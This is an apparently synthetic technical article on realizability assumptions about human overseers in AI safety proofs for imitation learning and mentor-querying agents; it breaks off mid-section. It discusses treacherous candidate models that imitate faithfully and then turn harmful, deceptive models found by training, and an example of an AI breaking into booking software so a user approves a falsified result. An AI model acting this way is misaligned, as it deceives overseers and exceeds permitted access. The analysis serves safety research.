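# Realizability assumptions about human overseers in AI safety proofs

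## What it means to assume the human is in the model class

In learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data and how fast, a learner begins with a set of candidate descriptions. Realizability is the assumption that one of them is true. In AI safety, the system often has to learn about a person. Researchers have proved that certain AI systems will behave acceptably as long as they can imitate someone, ask someone for help, infer what someone wants, or have someone judge their answers. These proofs usually assume that one of the candidates correctly describes the person's behaviour.

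*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the realizability assumption impractical and notes that much of the theory of imitation depends on it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that realizability works only when the learner is more expressive than its environment. That condition fails when the environment contains agents about as capable as the learner or agents who can predict its actions, and a human overseer may well be both.

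### A supervisor who looks at the context

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files and has to ask a supervisor before deleting anything. In 80% of requests, the file has a backup. The supervisor approves 95% of the deletions with a backup and 5% of those without. The agent can see whether there is a backup, and it learns from a log of past decisions so that it can eventually stop asking. But its designers let it model the supervisor only as someone who approves a fixed share of requests, whatever the context.

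The approval rate that best fits the log is 77% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). The agent therefore predicts approval with probability 77% even when there is no backup, where the true figure is 5%. If it treats anything above 75% as permission, it will delete files that nobody can restore. A longer log would make the 77% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### The definitions

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | x) for action a in situation x. The supervisor and the agent each have one. A situation can include as much information as the theorist chooses. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), it is the whole history so far, so a single policy can describe a person who gets tired or changes their mind.

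The *model class*, Π, is the set of candidates the learner can choose among, and π* is the person's actual policy. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) defines realizability as π* ∈ Π and *misspecification* as π* ∉ Π. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines realizability in terms of error, requiring that some member h* of the class have L(h*) = 0, where L is the probability of a wrong prediction. This version is slightly weaker because h* may be wrong about situations that never come up in the data, which matters only if the system later meets one.

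Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the assumption matters by training small language models to copy an expert's answers. In one condition, they made the expert by further training the student's own base model, which guarantees that the student can represent it. The students matched the expert on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. In the other condition, the student could not represent the expert. For school mathematics, this expert was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right, and the students fell well short of it. None of the experts was a person, and they differed in more than whether the student could represent them. The result is therefore a reason to take the assumption seriously, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow if the assumption failed for a human expert.

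Exact membership is a lot to ask of any class. *Approximate realizability* asks for a member that comes close, and *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) has a strict form of it:

min over π in Π of max over x, a of |π(a | x) − π*(a | x)| ≤ ε

This means that some candidate's probabilities are within ε of the person's for every action in every situation. For the file supervisor, the best candidate by this measure approves 50% of the time and is off by 45 percentage points in both contexts, so ε is 0.45. By the earlier measure, fit to the log, the best candidate approves 77% of the time. So "the closest model in the class" is undefined until we specify how to measure closeness.

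The error of that closest member is the *best-in-class error*. For deterministic policies, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures it as the probability of departing from the expert at least once during a run. This is demanding over long runs, because a candidate with a 99.9% chance of agreeing with the expert at each step, independent of other steps, will still depart at least once in a thousand steps about 63% of the time.

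*KL divergence* measures how badly one distribution, Q, predicts data that come from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

It is zero only when the two agree. With natural logarithms, the 77% model scores 0.12 on requests with a backup and 1.21 on requests without one. The average is 0.34, the lowest possible for any fixed share. An average like this can look tolerable even when most of the error comes from the rare and dangerous context.

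A Bayesian learner also needs a *prior weight* for each candidate, w(π), which is its probability before any data arrive. The weights add up to one. After each decision, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to what the person did, then rescales. A candidate that starts with zero weight therefore never gains any, so for such a learner realizability means w(π*) > 0. That weight can still be tiny. Cohen and colleagues suggest a class containing every program that computes a policy, with weights proportional to 2^(−program length). This class includes nearly anyone's behaviour, but a policy that takes a thousand more bits to write down than another starts with a weight 2^1000 times smaller.

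*Regret* is how much worse the learner does than some stated comparison:

regret = expected reward of the comparison − expected reward of the learner

The strength of a regret guarantee depends on what the agent is compared with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a human mentor who starts from the same state. The textbook compares it with the best member of the class, as do agnostic guarantees, which don't assume realizability. Suppose the file agent now makes yes-or-no predictions. The best context-blind prediction is "always approve", which is wrong 23% of the time. An agent that predicts this has zero regret against its class, but it is wrong about 95% of the requests that have no backup.

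### How rich a class is

The obvious remedy is a bigger class. For a finite class Π of yes-or-no rules that contains the true one, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that log(|Π|/δ)/ε random examples are enough to get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 1%, 1,843 examples are enough for a million rules, and 3,224 are enough for a trillion. Enlarging the class therefore takes few extra examples, though it may take much more computation.

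Counting candidates doesn't work when the class is infinite, so theorists use two other measures of richness. One is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, a class might contain the rule "approve if the file is smaller than some limit", with one candidate for each possible limit. For any single file, one candidate approves it and another refuses it. For two files of different sizes, no candidate approves the larger and refuses the smaller. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many limits. When the dimension is infinite, no number of random examples is sure to be enough, because whatever answers the learner has seen, the class can still allow either answer in situations it hasn't seen.

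The *Littlestone dimension* applies when situations arrive one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary. It is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner while some member of the class still fits all the answers. It is infinite for the size limits, because the adversary can ask about a file in the middle of the range, declare the learner's guess wrong, move to the middle of whichever half remains, and repeat this forever. Plaut and colleagues need the mentor's class to have a finite VC dimension if situations arise with enough randomness, and a finite Littlestone dimension if there may be no randomness.

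A designer can't simply include every conceivable supervisor in the model class. A class of all programs gets around this limit by giving programs unequal prior weights, but people whose behaviour takes a long program to describe then get less prior weight.

### Random behaviour can be in the class

A model class can contain a person who behaves inconsistently, because it may include random policies. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features for each. The agent says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but works by intuition and can't state the probabilities. The class contains all 531,441 combinations of these probabilities, so realizability holds exactly. If the agent said yes to even one feature with probability 1/2, realizability would fail.

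Realizability fails for a class of deterministic policies, such as the one Plaut and colleagues use, if the mentor gives two different answers in the same state. Even if no two states are ever quite identical, the class still has to contain a policy that depends on whatever small detail separated them.

Behaviour can also appear random because the learner fails to record something that affects it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the example of predicting a papaya's taste from its colour and softness, where two papayas can match on both and taste different. Suppose the file agent's log had no column for backups. As far as the agent could tell, the supervisor would approve 77% of requests at random, and the context-blind class contains exactly that policy. The supervisor would then be in the class, but only while four requests in five have a backup. In a month when half of them do, the approval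 rate would drop to 50% without any change in how the supervisor decides.

### Four roles for the person

What has to be in the class depends on what the person is there to do.

A *demonstrator* acts, and the system tries to reproduce the actions. The candidates in the model class are policies. One example is Cohen and colleagues' imitator, a conservative Bayesian learner that returns control to the demonstrator when its leading models disagree.

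A *mentor* chooses an action when the system asks. The candidates are again policies, but each request (a *query*) takes the mentor's time, so the proof has to bound the number of queries as well as the harm.

When the human is treated as a *source of preferences*, the system observes the person's choices or ratings and tries to infer what they want. Each candidate model has two parts, a set of wants and an account of how those wants produce choices, and both have to be right.

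A *judge* decides which answer or argument is correct. Proofs often replace the judge with a *human oracle*, a formal device that answers each question put to it. If the proof involves no learning, the realizability assumption is that real people answer as the oracle does.

### Membership, link and competence

People often confuse the claim that the human is in the model class with two other claims. The claim itself, *membership*, is that the class contains the person's behaviour. *Link* is the claim that the behaviour reveals what the person wants, and *competence* is the claim that the person acts safely or judges correctly. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false, as three more examples show, each with a file supervisor facing the same context-blind agent.

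The first supervisor, at the end of a long shift, approves everything without reading it. The model class includes "approve 100%", so the assumption that the human is in the class holds. But the approvals provide no evidence of what this supervisor wants, and harmful deletions go through.

The second overseer wants free disk space and approves exactly those deletions that free a lot of it, whether or not the files are backed up. These decisions perfectly match what the overseer wants, but they are dangerous, and they depend on file size, which no candidate in the model class takes into account.

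The third supervisor follows a company rulebook that forbids deletion without a backup, but privately thinks the rule is silly. This supervisor is safe, but the model class still has no candidate who checks for backups, and the approvals reveal the rulebook rather than the supervisor's own wishes.

Plaut and colleagues remark in a footnote that realizability implies nothing about how much reward the mentor earns. Low regret doesn't show that the mentor is competent either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the agent's chance is 88% and the mentor's is 90%, regret is 0.02. If the chances are 9% and 10%, regret is 0.01, a better score even though catastrophe is far more likely. They think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always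 safe, and that without one it may be best to drop the application. Human drivers, for example, don't always drive well, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that a model can imitate them better on average by improving on routine trajectories while responding less safely to rare hazards.

The link can fail even when a model predicts every rating correctly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the output's actual acceptability, s is a feature, such as length, that people rewarded even though it has no real connection to acceptability, and α is the weight on q. A class that contains r satisfies membership, but a system that maximises r will partly optimise for s. The simplest explanation of someone's choices can't be relied on to separate q from s, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's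 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

For human judges, competence is usually the weakest assumption. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines asking an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The user's rule, "approve if my name is on the list", is very easy to represent, and the approval does reflect a wish for a table. But the verdict is wrong because the user could see only part of what happened.

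The three claims come to different things in different roles:

| Role | Membership | Link | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | The class contains the person's policy | Not needed if copying is the whole aim | The person's own actions are safe |
| Mentor | The class contains the policy the mentor follows when asked | Not needed if matching the mentor is the whole aim | The mentor avoids catastrophe |
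| Source of preferences | The class contains the rule that produces the person's choices | The choices single out the person's real wants | Acting on those wants is safe |
| Judge | The oracle answers as the person would | The verdict reflects what the judge wants from an answer | The verdict is correct |

### Questions to put to a guarantee

1. **Which class?** Find out what the candidates are, what information they can depend on and whether they may be random. If the learner is Bayesian, ask how much prior weight someone like the actual overseer would get.
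2. **Which role?** A result about a demonstrator doesn't carry over to a judge just because both are human.
3. **Which of membership, link and competence does the proof assume?** Whatever it leaves out, and the application needs, has to come from evidence about the people who will do the job.
4. **Where does each one enter?** Some assumptions stand in the statement of the theorem. Others sit in a definition, where they are easier to miss. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 proof, for instance, has a "correct" action at every step, and in the part about avoiding catastrophe that means whatever the mentor would do, safe or not.

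## Locating the assumption in a proof about an AI that imitates a person

The realizability assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* is easy to find because Cohen and colleagues number it. Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator's policy, π*, belongs to the model class Π. The first three theorems require no other assumption about how the person behaves.

In exchange for assuming realizability, Cohen and colleagues drop two conditions that earlier proofs about imitation relied on. The first is that the world restarts, so a driving system that crashes gets a new car and an identical road. The second is that there is a limit to how bad a mistake can be. A 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell doesn't assume realizability, but it needs both conditions. Cohen and colleagues want an imitator that has only one car, learns while it drives, and keeps disasters unlikely however bad they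 are.

### How the imitator chooses

The designer supplies a class of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight, and a small number α. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the candidates' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. The imitator's own actions change nothing.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a top set. A candidate gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α lets more candidates in, up to a maximum of 1/α.
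3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator, who picks the action.

In symbols, where x is the whole history so far:

probability of taking action a unaided = min over π in the top set of π(a | x)

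θ = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions

Suppose an imitator is learning to do the file supervisor's job. Every file so far has had a backup, and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Current weight | Probability of deleting a file with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 95% of files, whatever the context | 0.900 | 0.95 |
| Deletes 90% of files, whatever the context | 0.099 | 0.90 |
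| Deletes 95% of files with a backup, 5% of those without (the truth) | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Now the first file without a backup arrives. If α is 0.01, the true candidate is not in the top set, because 0.001 is less than 0.01 × 1. The imitator deletes the file with probability 0.90, keeps it with probability 0.05 and queries with probability 0.05. If α is 0.0001, the true candidate is in the top set. The minimum probability for deleting falls to 0.05 and the minimum for keeping stays at 0.05, so the imitator queries with probability 0.90. The file is then deleted with probability 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095, counting the times the supervisor is queried and chooses to delete, compared with 0.05 if the supervisor acted alone.

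The class contained the true model in both cases, but the imitator could be safe only if that model also had enough weight to enter the top set.

### What the theorems promise

Let w be the prior weight on π*. Theorem 2 comes first logically, because the safety result depends on it:

P(π* is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

The proof tracks the inverse of π*'s current weight, which starts at 1/w. As long as the person's actions come from π*, the expected value of this quantity never rises. The chance that a non-negative quantity with that property ever reaches 1/α is at most its starting value divided by 1/α, which here is α/w. Until it does, π* has a weight above α, which is enough to stay in the top set. The argument uses realizability twice, first to give π* a positive weight and then to ensure that the person's actions come from π*.

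Theorem 1 limits the querying. If |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The cube arises because the imitator sees the person's choice only when it queries. Cohen and colleagues first bound the total squared disagreement among top candidates for a learner that sees every action. The imitator queries with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ. The theorem forces the frequency of queries towards zero, but a finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If θ fell as 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

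Theorem 5 is the safety result. Take any bad event B that could happen in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Write s for the right-hand side of Theorem 1. Then

P(B happens and π* stays in the top set) ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/27p)^(1/3))]³

For fixed t and s, this goes to zero as p does, though slowly. As long as π* is in the top set, the minimum probability that set gives an action is at most π*'s probability for it. Queries add θ times π*'s probability. So the total chance of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the person in charge. In the file example, that limit is 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, the figure above. The rest of the proof multiplies these factors over the run and uses Theorem 1 to limit their product.

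This step makes the imitator safe, but it fails if π* is not in the top set. If every candidate in the top set gives a harmful action a high probability, the minimum is high too, and the imitator takes the action without asking.

Theorem 5 also requires a condition called *fairness*, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to who chose the earlier actions. A supervisor who pays less attention as queries become rarer would break this condition, even if some candidate described that decline perfectly.

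The prior weight appears in all of these places:

| Where | How w enters | What happens as w goes to zero with α fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | w must be above zero | At zero, every theorem lapses |
| Choice of α | α should be a few orders of magnitude below w | α ends up above w |
| Theorem 2 | α/w | The guaranteed probability reaches zero at w = α, then turns negative |
| Theorem 1 | 24/w | The bound goes to infinity |
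| Theorem 5 | Inside s, and through the condition that π* stays in the top set | The bound passes 1, which any probability satisfies |

A designer can preserve Theorem 2 by shrinking α along with w. But Theorem 1 contains α⁻³ as well as 1/w, so its bound then grows as 1/w⁴. Theorems 3 and 4, which concern how closely the imitator's behaviour comes to match the person's, contain the same terms and apply only if α is below w.

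### Putting numbers in

Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001. This is a generous prior, since it gives the actual person a one in a hundred chance before any data arrive. By Theorem 2, the truth stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − 0.0001/0.01 = 0.99. By Theorem 1, the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is at most

2 × 10¹² × (2,400 + 12) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵

Each query probability is at most one, so an imitator could query at every step for 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about 150 million years at one decision per second, without exceeding this limit. The theorem therefore does not restrict how often the imitator will query over any practical period. If w is one in a million and α is again a hundredth of w, the bound is 4.8 × 10³¹.

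The problem carries over to Theorem 5. Rearranging the inequality in its proof shows that the bound can be below 1 only if p, the demonstrator's own chance of causing the bad event, is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With these numbers, p would have to be below about 10^(−73,000) even for a single decision.

For short runs, the step-by-step inequality is much more useful than the theorem. Since θ is at most one, each decision can at most double the probability of a bad course of events. So over ten decisions, the imitator is at most 1,024 times as likely as the demonstrator to cause it, as long as π* stays in the top set, but over a thousand decisions this limit is useless too.

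Both versions also leave a gap, because Theorem 5 covers only the runs in which π* stays in the top set, and Theorem 2 allows up to 1% of runs to fall outside it. If the demonstrator would cause some catastrophe once in a billion runs, the two theorems together can't rule out a 1% chance that the imitator causes it. Cutting α to 10⁻¹¹ would reduce that 1% to one in a billion but raise the bound on querying to 4.8 × 10³⁶.

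### The toy run

These figures come from the proof's bound, and the algorithm can do far better. For example, if the class had only one member, w would be 1 and the imitator would never query, but with two actions and α at 0.01, the bound would still be 72 million.

Cohen and colleagues' travel-agent example makes the same point less trivially. The imitator takes over the restaurant recommendations, starting with all 531,441 candidates. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other pattern of tastes. The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the program 20 times for 32,768 steps. It made about 487 queries per run, and no client ever quit.

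That is 1.5% of all steps, but on most steps no client needed anything and every candidate predicted that the agent would do nothing. Clients asked for a recommendation on about 12,300 steps, so the imitator sought help with roughly 4% of them. If the candidates start with equal weights, Theorem 1's bound for this set-up is 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

The run also shows how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000, candidates in the top set assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

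Two features of the example favor the imitator. Each probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the candidates differ by large amounts and the data separate them quickly. The true agent was also one of the same half-million candidates, so realizability held by design. The run is good evidence that the imitator queries far less than the theorem allows when realizability holds, but it gives no evidence about a real travel agent.

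### What the authors concede

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses, the need for a class that includes the truth and for a good choice of α. They write that the realizability assumption is "infeasible" in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to get one. They also don't know whether the dependence on α⁻³ can be improved.

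As a partial remedy for small w, they suggest that the imitator begin by querying many times in a row and that the designer treat the resulting weights as the prior. If half the weight is on candidates that confidently predict the wrong action, one query nearly doubles the weight on the truth. This works badly if the candidates almost always agree and each wrong one errs at a different moment, because each query then eliminates only one of them. It can't help if w is zero.

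The paper leaves approximate realizability out of scope but conjectures that if the candidate that best approximates the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will plausibly cause them rarely too. The existing proof doesn't establish this. If the closest candidate replaces π*, its inverse weight can rise on average, because the actions come from the demonstrator rather than from that candidate. The minimum over the top set can also be higher than the demonstrator's true probability.

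### Whether the result solves inner alignment

Michael Cohen presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and it drew more than a hundred comments. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making sure that a model selected for good performance isn't pursuing some goal of its own. The worry here is a *treacherous* candidate, one that predicts the demonstrator perfectly for a long time and then, at a critical moment, predicts something harmful. The imitator's defence is that the true candidate will disagree at that moment and trigger a query, which depends on the true candidate being in the top set.

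michaelcohen stated the realizability assumption in the post and argued that it is less troublesome here than elsewhere. A system that models the whole world has to model itself, but an imitator models only the demonstrator and can simply be bigger than the demonstrator. This is a fair answer to the worry, which Kosoy and Pathak raise, that a learner may be less expressive than what it has to learn. But it only makes w positive. A class big enough to hold a whole person has to share its prior weight among a vast number of candidates.

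Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued this point in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He guessed that w for a real person is below 2^(−10¹⁴) and gave an example in which the number of queries has to grow as 1/w. There are N equally likely candidates and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong candidates agree on a catastrophic action and only the true one objects. On each of the others, a different wrong candidate objects alone. Because every decision has one candidate disagreeing with all the rest, the imitator cannot tell which decision is the dangerous one, and it has to query every time to be safe.

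Cohen accepted that no method could do better in this case and that the proved bound is worse, but thought the case far-fetched. Cohen expected most candidates to make visible mistakes early on, so the queries would eliminate them in large batches. After that, the number of queries would depend on how much weight treacherous candidates have relative to the truth, and w would matter much less. Christiano replied that the safety argument then depended on this step, which needed its own proof.

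Vanessa Kosoy sketched a bound on the number of queries for a simplified case with two actions and deterministic candidates. If treacherous candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε and the truth has at least δ, the bound is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic humans, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen's best guess was that the truth takes less information to specify than a treacherous candidate, which must compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example by generating that subroutine from a compressed description. The usefulness of the guarantee depends on ε/δ, which neither of them had a way to measure.

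Koen Holtman showed that a small w can make the imitator fail, as well as loosening the bounds. There could be 10¹⁰ equally weighted candidates that all behave identically until the wrong ones turn on the demonstrator at the same moment. If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 candidates. Ties are broken arbitrarily, so the truth has about a one in a million chance of being among them. If it isn't, the imitator carries out the attack without querying the demonstrator. Realizability holds throughout, but the imitator fails because α is larger than w, and Theorem 2 gives no protection in that case. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every candidate is in the top set, so the attack triggers a query. Holtman accepted that the method provably works in that case, at least on some definitions of inner alignment.

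Other commenters doubted that the assumption would hold for neural networks. Vlad Mikulik thought the result depended heavily on it. In practice, an engineer might replace the top set with a collection of trained networks, but networks trained in similar ways can share the same errors, and none of them has to resemble the demonstrator. If they all make the same mistake, they agree, and the imitator acts. Cohen agreed with the concern and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

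Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, then withdrew the objection as a misreading. His lasting concern was that ordinary training searches for one good model and doesn't keep track of all the candidates. The search could therefore find a deceptive model first, even if the class contains a correct one.

Cohen's claim holds for the idealized learner when α is well below w. A treacherous candidate then can't produce an action alone while the truth is in the top set, and Rohin Shah was right to call this "solution-like". But nobody in the thread showed that a real person would have a large enough w to keep the number of queries practical, or that a trained neural network has anything equivalent to w.

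### Later proofs

No one seems to have proved the conjecture for this imitator since. The closest results concern other algorithms in easier settings. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, which predates Cohen and colleagues' paper, has an approximate version for fixed-length tasks. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* aims to match the best policy that the learner can represent. Its method restarts the learner from states the expert visited, and its guarantee against rapidly compounding errors needs an extra condition on the policy class.

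*Learning When to Stop* is closer to Cohen and colleagues' setting because its learner can also decline to continue. It does not assume realizability, and it judges each candidate by the worse of its results in two environments. But it covers only finite classes of deterministic policies, a deterministic expert and runs of fixed length. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the demonstrator may act randomly and the imitator cannot restart.

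*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the original authors, responds to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one from Christiano and one from Hubinger and colleagues. Rebutting those arguments would make imitation look safer in general, but it wouldn't provide the missing bound for a demonstrator outside the class.

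## Locating the assumption in proofs about an AI that asks a person for help

Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries the demonstrator so that it can keep behaving like the demonstrator. Other researchers want an agent that pursues reward and queries a person to avoid irreversible mistakes. Their proofs also assume that the person is in the model class, though this assumption can be harder to spot, and they require something else of the person.

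Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two small environments to show why such an agent needs a person. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Kosoy lets the agent hand a decision to a mentor and watch what the mentor does, instead of assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

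### From a nearly rational mentor to a sane one

In Kosoy's first version of this idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor knows the environment and the reward, but the agent knows neither. The agent has a countable list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward and a mentor, and the theorem assumes that one of them is true. The agent acts for itself when some action has a low enough expected loss over the whole future under its current beliefs, and otherwise queries the mentor.

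The threshold is 1/(β t^(1/3)), where t is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about and β measures how rational the mentor is. The agent therefore loses at most about t^(2/3)/β by acting alone on about t steps. It queries the mentor on about t^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/β on each, because the mentor may not make the best choice, so it loses about t^(2/3)/β by querying too. For these losses to vanish as t grows, β must grow faster than t^(2/3), so the mentor must be more careful when there is more to lose.

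Kosoy illustrated this for commenters with three actions: one leads to a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. The mentor's chance of choosing the trap has to shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is e^(−10,000) for a horizon of a million steps. The mentor can be almost indifferent between the other two actions, as long as the one that earns 1 is slightly more likely. Such a mentor earns only about half the available reward. Suppose the agent's hypotheses are the six ways of assigning these effects to the actions. The agent queries the mentor about t^(2/3) times, notes which action the mentor chooses most often, and takes that action from then on. It earns nearly all the available reward, but only because the mentor's most likely action is also the best one.

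Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, removed that requirement. The agent can now see its rewards, and the environment is a finite *Markov decision process*, which has a limited number of states and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the 2019 wording, a mentor is *ε-sane* if two things hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
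- The mentor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The best action can now be one that the mentor rarely takes. In exchange, regret against the best possible policy over n steps rises from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this is an increase from 10,000 to about 32,000 over a million steps, with a maximum reward of 1 per step.

### How the agent decides when to delegate

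The 2019 paper spells out the algorithm. The agent has N hypotheses, each of which pairs an environment with a mentor policy.

1. It starts with equal weight on every hypothesis, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a cutoff η.
2. At regular intervals, it draws one surviving hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
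3. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If any of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action in the current state, the agent queries.

Suppose the file agent has two hypotheses about a batch of old files. Under the first, an archive holds copies, and the supervisor deletes half of the files when asked. Under the second, there are no copies, and the supervisor never deletes. Both start with a weight of 50%, and η is 1%. When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it would delete a file, but the second hypothesis rules out the supervisor doing that, so the agent queries. If the supervisor deletes a file, the weight of the second hypothesis drops to zero and the agent can delete freely. If the supervisor keeps seven files in a row, the weight of the first hypothesis falls to 1/129, which is below η, so the agent discards it and leaves the files in place.

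Now suppose there are no copies and the supervisor deletes 1% of these files by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in seven queries is 6.8%, and a single mistake is enough for the agent to conclude that deletion is safe and keep deleting such files.

This happens because the supervisor is outside the model class. Kosoy's theorem requires every hypothesis to pair its environment with a mentor who is sane in that environment. Assuming that the supervisor is in the model class therefore also assumes much of the supervisor's competence, and a person who ever enters a trap satisfies neither assumption.

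The theorem assumes realizability without listing it as an assumption. It bounds the regret "for any k" from 1 to N, where k is the index of the true hypothesis, so it doesn't cover a mentor who is missing from the list. The proof relies on this in two places. The first is the limit on queries, where it shows that each query yields at least a certain amount of information, on average, about which hypothesis is true. Only ln N of information is available in total, so the expected number of queries is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The second is the Bayesian update, which divides by the total probability that the surviving hypotheses gave to what just happened. If they all gave it zero, Kosoy lets the agent do anything, since the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about ηN. With a mentor outside the class, they could all give zero probability to what happens at the first query.

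The regret bound, as a share of the maximum reward, is

regret ≤ C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (τ + 1) / H]^(1/4)

Here H is the effective horizon, |A| is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is an unspecified constant. If C is 1 and τ is 0, then with 100 hypotheses, two actions, an ε of 0.1 and a horizon of a million steps, the bound is 86, although regret can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take a horizon of about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ steps. Ten times as many hypotheses would require a horizon over a million times longer for the same bound, so a designer can't easily enlarge the class to be surer that it includes the real mentor.

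### Why a limit on the mentor's policy is necessary

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's 2024 paper doesn't use Bayes' rule and allows infinitely many possible situations. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either picks an action y or queries a mentor. The payoff, μ(x, y), is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes the payoff and learns only what the mentor does when queried. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs over all T steps, and regret compares the mentor's overall chance with the agent's.

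Small shortfalls at each step can bring a product close to zero even when their average is small. If the agent falls short by 1/√T at each step, its average shortfall vanishes as T grows, which would be enough for most of learning theory. But when T is 10,000, the shortfall is 1% per step, and 0.99 to the power of 10,000 is about 2 × 10^(−44).

Plaut and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 shows that the problem can't be solved without some limit on the mentor's policy. Without one, if the share of steps on which an algorithm queries the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that catastrophe becomes nearly certain even though the mentor would always have avoided it.

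The proof builds a bad case on a line. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions.

1. Divide the line into f equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which action is right there. The mentor knows all the answers.
2. Give the right action a payoff of 1. The wrong action also pays 1 at the edges of a section but falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how steeply payoffs can change.
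3. Because every section starts afresh at its edge, a query in one section reveals nothing about any other.
4. Choose f to be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than T. Most sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there, and it visits each of them many times.

For example, suppose L is 1 and an agent queries 10,000 times in a million steps, with 20,000 sections. At least half the sections get no query, and in those the agent is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 250,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1/80,000 each, and avoids catastrophe with probability about e^(−3.1), or 4%. If there were a million sections instead, each mistake would add too little risk to matter, which is why f has to be well below T.

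The mentor in this construction is perfectly safe and consistent, but the agent still fails because the mentor's policy can switch between actions any number of times. The class of policies in the construction has VC dimension f, which is unbounded as T grows.

### What the agent can do with a limit

Theorem 5.2 supplies the limit. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class Π that the agent knows and that has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are random enough. The algorithm works as follows:

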